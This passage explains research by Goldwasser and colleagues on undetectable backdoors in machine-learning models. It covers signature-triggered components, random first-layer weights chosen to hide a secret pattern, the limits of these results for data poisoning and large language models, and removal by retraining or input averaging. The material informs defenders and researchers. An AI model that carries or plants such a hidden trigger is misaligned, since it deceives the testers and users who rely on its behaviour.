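The first uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component to a finished model. This component checks whether an input contains a valid signature and changes the model's answer if it does. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions however many inputs they try. A tester who can inspect the model's parameters might notice the component that checks signatures.

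The second kind also withstands inspection of the parameters, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain simple models. In one of these, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. A dishonest trainer chooses these numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly chosen ones, even if the tester has the training data. Someone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

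An attacker who only poisons data can't add a component to the model or choose its random numbers, because the developer runs the training. They have to rely on what ordinary training learns from their examples, and the proofs don't show that a backdoor learned this way can be undetectable. They also don't show that a backdoor in a large language model can stay hidden from someone who inspects the model's parameters. Customers who outsource training have much more reason to worry about these results than developers who train on web text do.

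An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A customer who distrusts the trainer can train a new model, if they can afford to. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss neutralising a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This can work when the trigger is a small change to an image or a list of measurements. It is harder to apply to text, where changing one word can change the correct answer.
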